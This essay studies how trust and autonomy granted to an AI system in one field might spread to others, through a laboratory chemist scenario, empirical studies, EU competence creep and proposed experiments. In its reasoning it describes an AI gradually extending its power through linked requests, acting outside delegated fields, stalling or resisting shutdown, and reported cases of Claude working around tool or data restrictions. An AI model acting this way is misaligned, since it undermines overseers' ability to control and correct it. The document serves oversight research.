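Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Many had apparently moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise a good programmer, but it catches only the problems the user notices. The people who kept using the agent may differ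 from those who gave up early.

Less careful checking isn't always harmful within the field where the system has earned trust. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff screen luggage. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If the chemist behaved the same way while reviewing 1,000 plans, she would miss 35 bad ones when half the plans were bad, but only 3 when 1 per cent were. The laboratory would be safer in the second case, even though she missed a much larger share of the bad plans.

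The same habits become dangerous when she brings them to a field where the system is still unreliable. In the earlier example, the system made 30 mistakes in 100 decisions about private data. A reviewer who misses 7 per cent of them lets about two through, while one who misses 30 per cent lets nine through. She would probably become more careful after finding several mistakes, but a leaked health record may go unnoticed for years.

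Lack of practice can also make the original boundary harder to restore. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before their centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so the patients may have differed. If the decline was real, a similar loss of skill could turn a change in behaviour into an actual lapse of authority. A chemist who hasn't assessed a toxic risk for two years may no longer judge such risks better than the system, even if the system has not improved.

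People sometimes hand over judgements of value as well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the user might be losing touch with reality, with their own values or with control of their actions. They found a severe risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and it rose over time. Some users let Claude pass definite moral verdicts on people they knew, or sent messages that Claude had written in full. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly.

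These findings show that people do cede value judgements to AI and may like doing so. They are not evidence that relying on AI for code leads people to rely on it for moral judgements, since someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner may never have asked it to write a program.

A team can protect itself by tracking its checks separately in each field. It could also plant a few mistakes in the system's proposals about private data and see how many its reviewers catch. If the reviewers start to miss them, the team knows that its control over private data has weakened, even if the syntheses are going well. The chemist should also decide some cases herself before she sees the system's answer, to keep up the skill her review depends on.

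### Powers that grow through links between fields

The European Union's treaties give it only the powers that its member states have conferred on it, but critics complain of "competence creep", in which it comes to regulate matters that the states never handed over. ("Competence" here means legal power, not skill.) In 1958 the political scientist Ernst Haas described one cause, which he called spillover. For instance, governments that pool their coal and steel industries soon have reason to coordinate the railways that carry the coal.

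A dispute over tobacco shows how this can work in law. The EU may harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between countries, but it may not harmonise them simply to protect public health. In 1998 it used its powers over the market to ban nearly all tobacco advertising. Germany challenged the ban, and the European Court of Justice annulled it in 2000, in part because forbidding advertisements on café parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade in those products. The EU adopted a narrower ban in 2003, which the Court upheld in 2006. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill has argued that the Court's case law became a "drafting guide", from which legislators learned how to word measures that would survive a challenge.

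The AI system could extend its power beyond synthesis routes in a similar way. It could ask to buy reagents because a route needs them, to choose the suppliers because the reagents have to arrive on time, and to set the technicians' shifts because somebody has to start the reaction at six in the morning. Each request has some justification. This could happen even if the system doesn't want power. If it learns from which requests the director approves, it will come to describe more and more of what it does as part of planning a route.

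The comparison has limits, because ministers from the member states voted for most of the laws that critics describe as creep. In many cases, people entitled to move the boundary did move it, even if they did not always say so. Supporters of the laws would add that the ministers had good reason, because a single market achieves little if every country can block goods with its own rules. Decisions in the laboratory are also linked, since a system that may choose routes isn't much use if it must wait three days for permission to buy a bottle of solvent.

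The team can allow for those links without letting the system define them. It could let the system spend up to £200 on reagents for each approved route, buying only from suppliers the institute has already vetted. The director would have to decide on anything beyond that, and each new permission would expire after six months unless she renewed it. Once a year, the panel that settles disputes about domains should also review everything the system controls. If the panel considered only one request at a time, it could find each one reasonable and still end up with a system that ran the laboratory.

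### Why expertise usually stays within bounds

The behavior of human experts suggests that a partial lapse can stay partial. Millions of people work without direction in the field they know best and follow instructions on almost everything else. A surgeon who would never take a layman's advice about an operation still fastens her seat belt when a flight attendant tells her to. Raz's pharmacologist defers on building standards and sees no inconsistency in doing so.

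Pauling and other famous trespassers are weaker counterexamples than they look, because an expert who gives confident opinions outside their field may never disobey a legitimate instruction as a result. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is very common, especially on questions that belong to several fields at once, but his examples concern such opinions. He accuses the biologist Richard Dawkins, for instance, of trespassing on the philosophy of religion, and Dawkins can write about God and still follow safety instructions in a church.

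Knowing more can also make people more willing to defer. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning describe research in which people who lacked basic knowledge of scientific method were mostly dismissive of scientists, while those who understood the method and its limits trusted them more. The research doesn't show that learning the method caused the trust. Still, someone who has spent years mastering one difficult subject has some idea of what it would take to master another.

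It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to an AI system. The surgeon also obeys because she has been a passenger all her life, other passengers would stare at her, and the airline could have her removed. An AI system has no such upbringing and may have little to lose. Its training can include many examples of deferring in one field and deciding in another. But a single round of further training can change its behaviour in every field at once, whereas learning a new operation doesn't change how a surgeon behaves on a plane.

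### Field, reversibility and type of act

So far the boundaries have mostly been between fields, such as routes and health records. The team could instead let the system decide anything that people can reverse, or base the boundaries on whether the system is advising the team, acting on its own decision, or resisting correction. These boundaries protect against different ways a lapse can spread.

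| Boundary | Inference from success | Training | Declining review | Links between fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By field | Strong, if each field has its own test | Uncertain | Weak | Weak |
| By reversibility | Limits the damage | Uncertain | Fairly strong | Weak against many small steps |
| By type of act | Strong against resistance | Probably the most robust | Weak | Weak |

Limiting a lapse to specific fields works well against careless inferences from competence in one field to competence in another, because the team can require separate evidence for each. It works less well where fields are linked, or where one decision involves both a technical estimate and a value judgement. Reviewers may also miss when the system has crossed from one field into another.

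If the boundary were set by reversibility, the system would refer every irreversible decision to the team, however confident it was and however good its record. There should be few such decisions, so the chemist can give each one proper attention. But somebody has to judge which decisions are reversible. Deleting the only copy of a volunteer's records clearly isn't. Changing supplier looks reversible, but the team can't switch back if the old supplier has closed. Many reversible steps may also add up to something the team can't undo, for instance if the last person who knew how to plan a synthesis without the system has left.

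Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to draw a boundary by type of act. He expects the safety of AI systems to depend mostly on motives to reject "rogue" actions, and much less on whether the systems want the same long-term outcomes as people. These motives need not resemble human ones in every respect, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. Odd views about the ideal laboratory would matter far less in an AI system that reliably refused to deceive the chemist or block a shutdown.

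A rule against resisting correction applies equally to solvents and health records, so the system can follow it without recognising where one field ends. If the effects of training spread between fields, they could reinforce the rule, because the system can practise accepting correction in every field. Jagadeesh and colleagues included openness to correction among the traits they trained and found broad improvements. The rule also makes no exception for a good record, so being right about chemistry never entitles the system to lock the chemist out of its settings.

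Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with long-term goals might look for the nearest option that its rules do not exclude. A system forbidden to refuse a shutdown could keep asking for ten more minutes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude worked around a restriction on data or on one of its tools instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. The cases show that restricting one method does not reliably make a model give up on the task. They do not show a lapse spreading, because nothing suggests that Claude had gained independence in one field and extended it to another. A collection of incidents also does not show how often a model stops when it meets a restriction.

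The rule about resistance doesn't make people check the system's work or stop them from handing over too much. For example, if the chemist accepts every recommendation about volunteers without reading it, the system is making those decisions, even though officially it only advises.

The team therefore has reason to use all three boundaries. The system could advise on anything, but it could act alone only on reversible decisions in fields where it has passed a test. It would not be allowed to resist correction in any field. By switching supplier in August, it would be acting in a field that nobody had delegated to it, and its success with synthesis routes would not justify the switch.

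### Testing whether a lapse spreads

Researchers could directly test the effect of training by using several copies of one model. They would train one group to decide synthesis routes for itself, even when a chemist instructs it otherwise. A control group would get the same practice at planning routes but would learn to follow the chemist's instructions. Both groups would improve at chemistry, so skill alone could not explain any later difference in obedience.

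The researchers would then compare how often each group overrides instructions in other fields, both neighbouring ones, such as solvents, and distant ones, such as purchasing, health records and shutdown. Only cases where the model disagrees with the instruction are informative, since a model that agrees will comply whether or not it defers. The tests should give the models working tools, because Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to action.

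If the control models override 2 per cent of instructions they disagree with and the others override 4 per cent, the test would need about 1,100 disagreements from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data may produce models that behave differently. The models' written reasoning would help explain the results but might be incomplete. Lindsey warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

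The researchers could test the effect of explanations by telling half the models in the independent group that the team had delegated routes for practical reasons, and the other half that the models now had better judgement than the chemist. The findings of Li and colleagues suggest that the second half would override more instructions in other fields. If both halves behaved alike, the team could worry less about how it explains a handover.

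A separate trial would have to study the overseers. It would randomly assign teams to work for six months with one of two AI systems, one that plans chemical syntheses almost perfectly and one that often makes mistakes in planning them. Both systems would be equally unreliable about health records. If the teams using the system that was better at chemistry missed more of its mistakes about health records, that would be good evidence that their trust had spread from chemistry to health records.

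The results would also help the team decide how wide a margin to leave. If independence over routes spread to solvents but no further, the team could treat the two as a single domain and hand them over only after the system had passed a test on both. If it spread to decisions about shutdown, no measured lead over the chemist, however large, would justify training the system to ignore her about routes. The team would do better to let the system choose routes while still training it to follow any instruction she gave.
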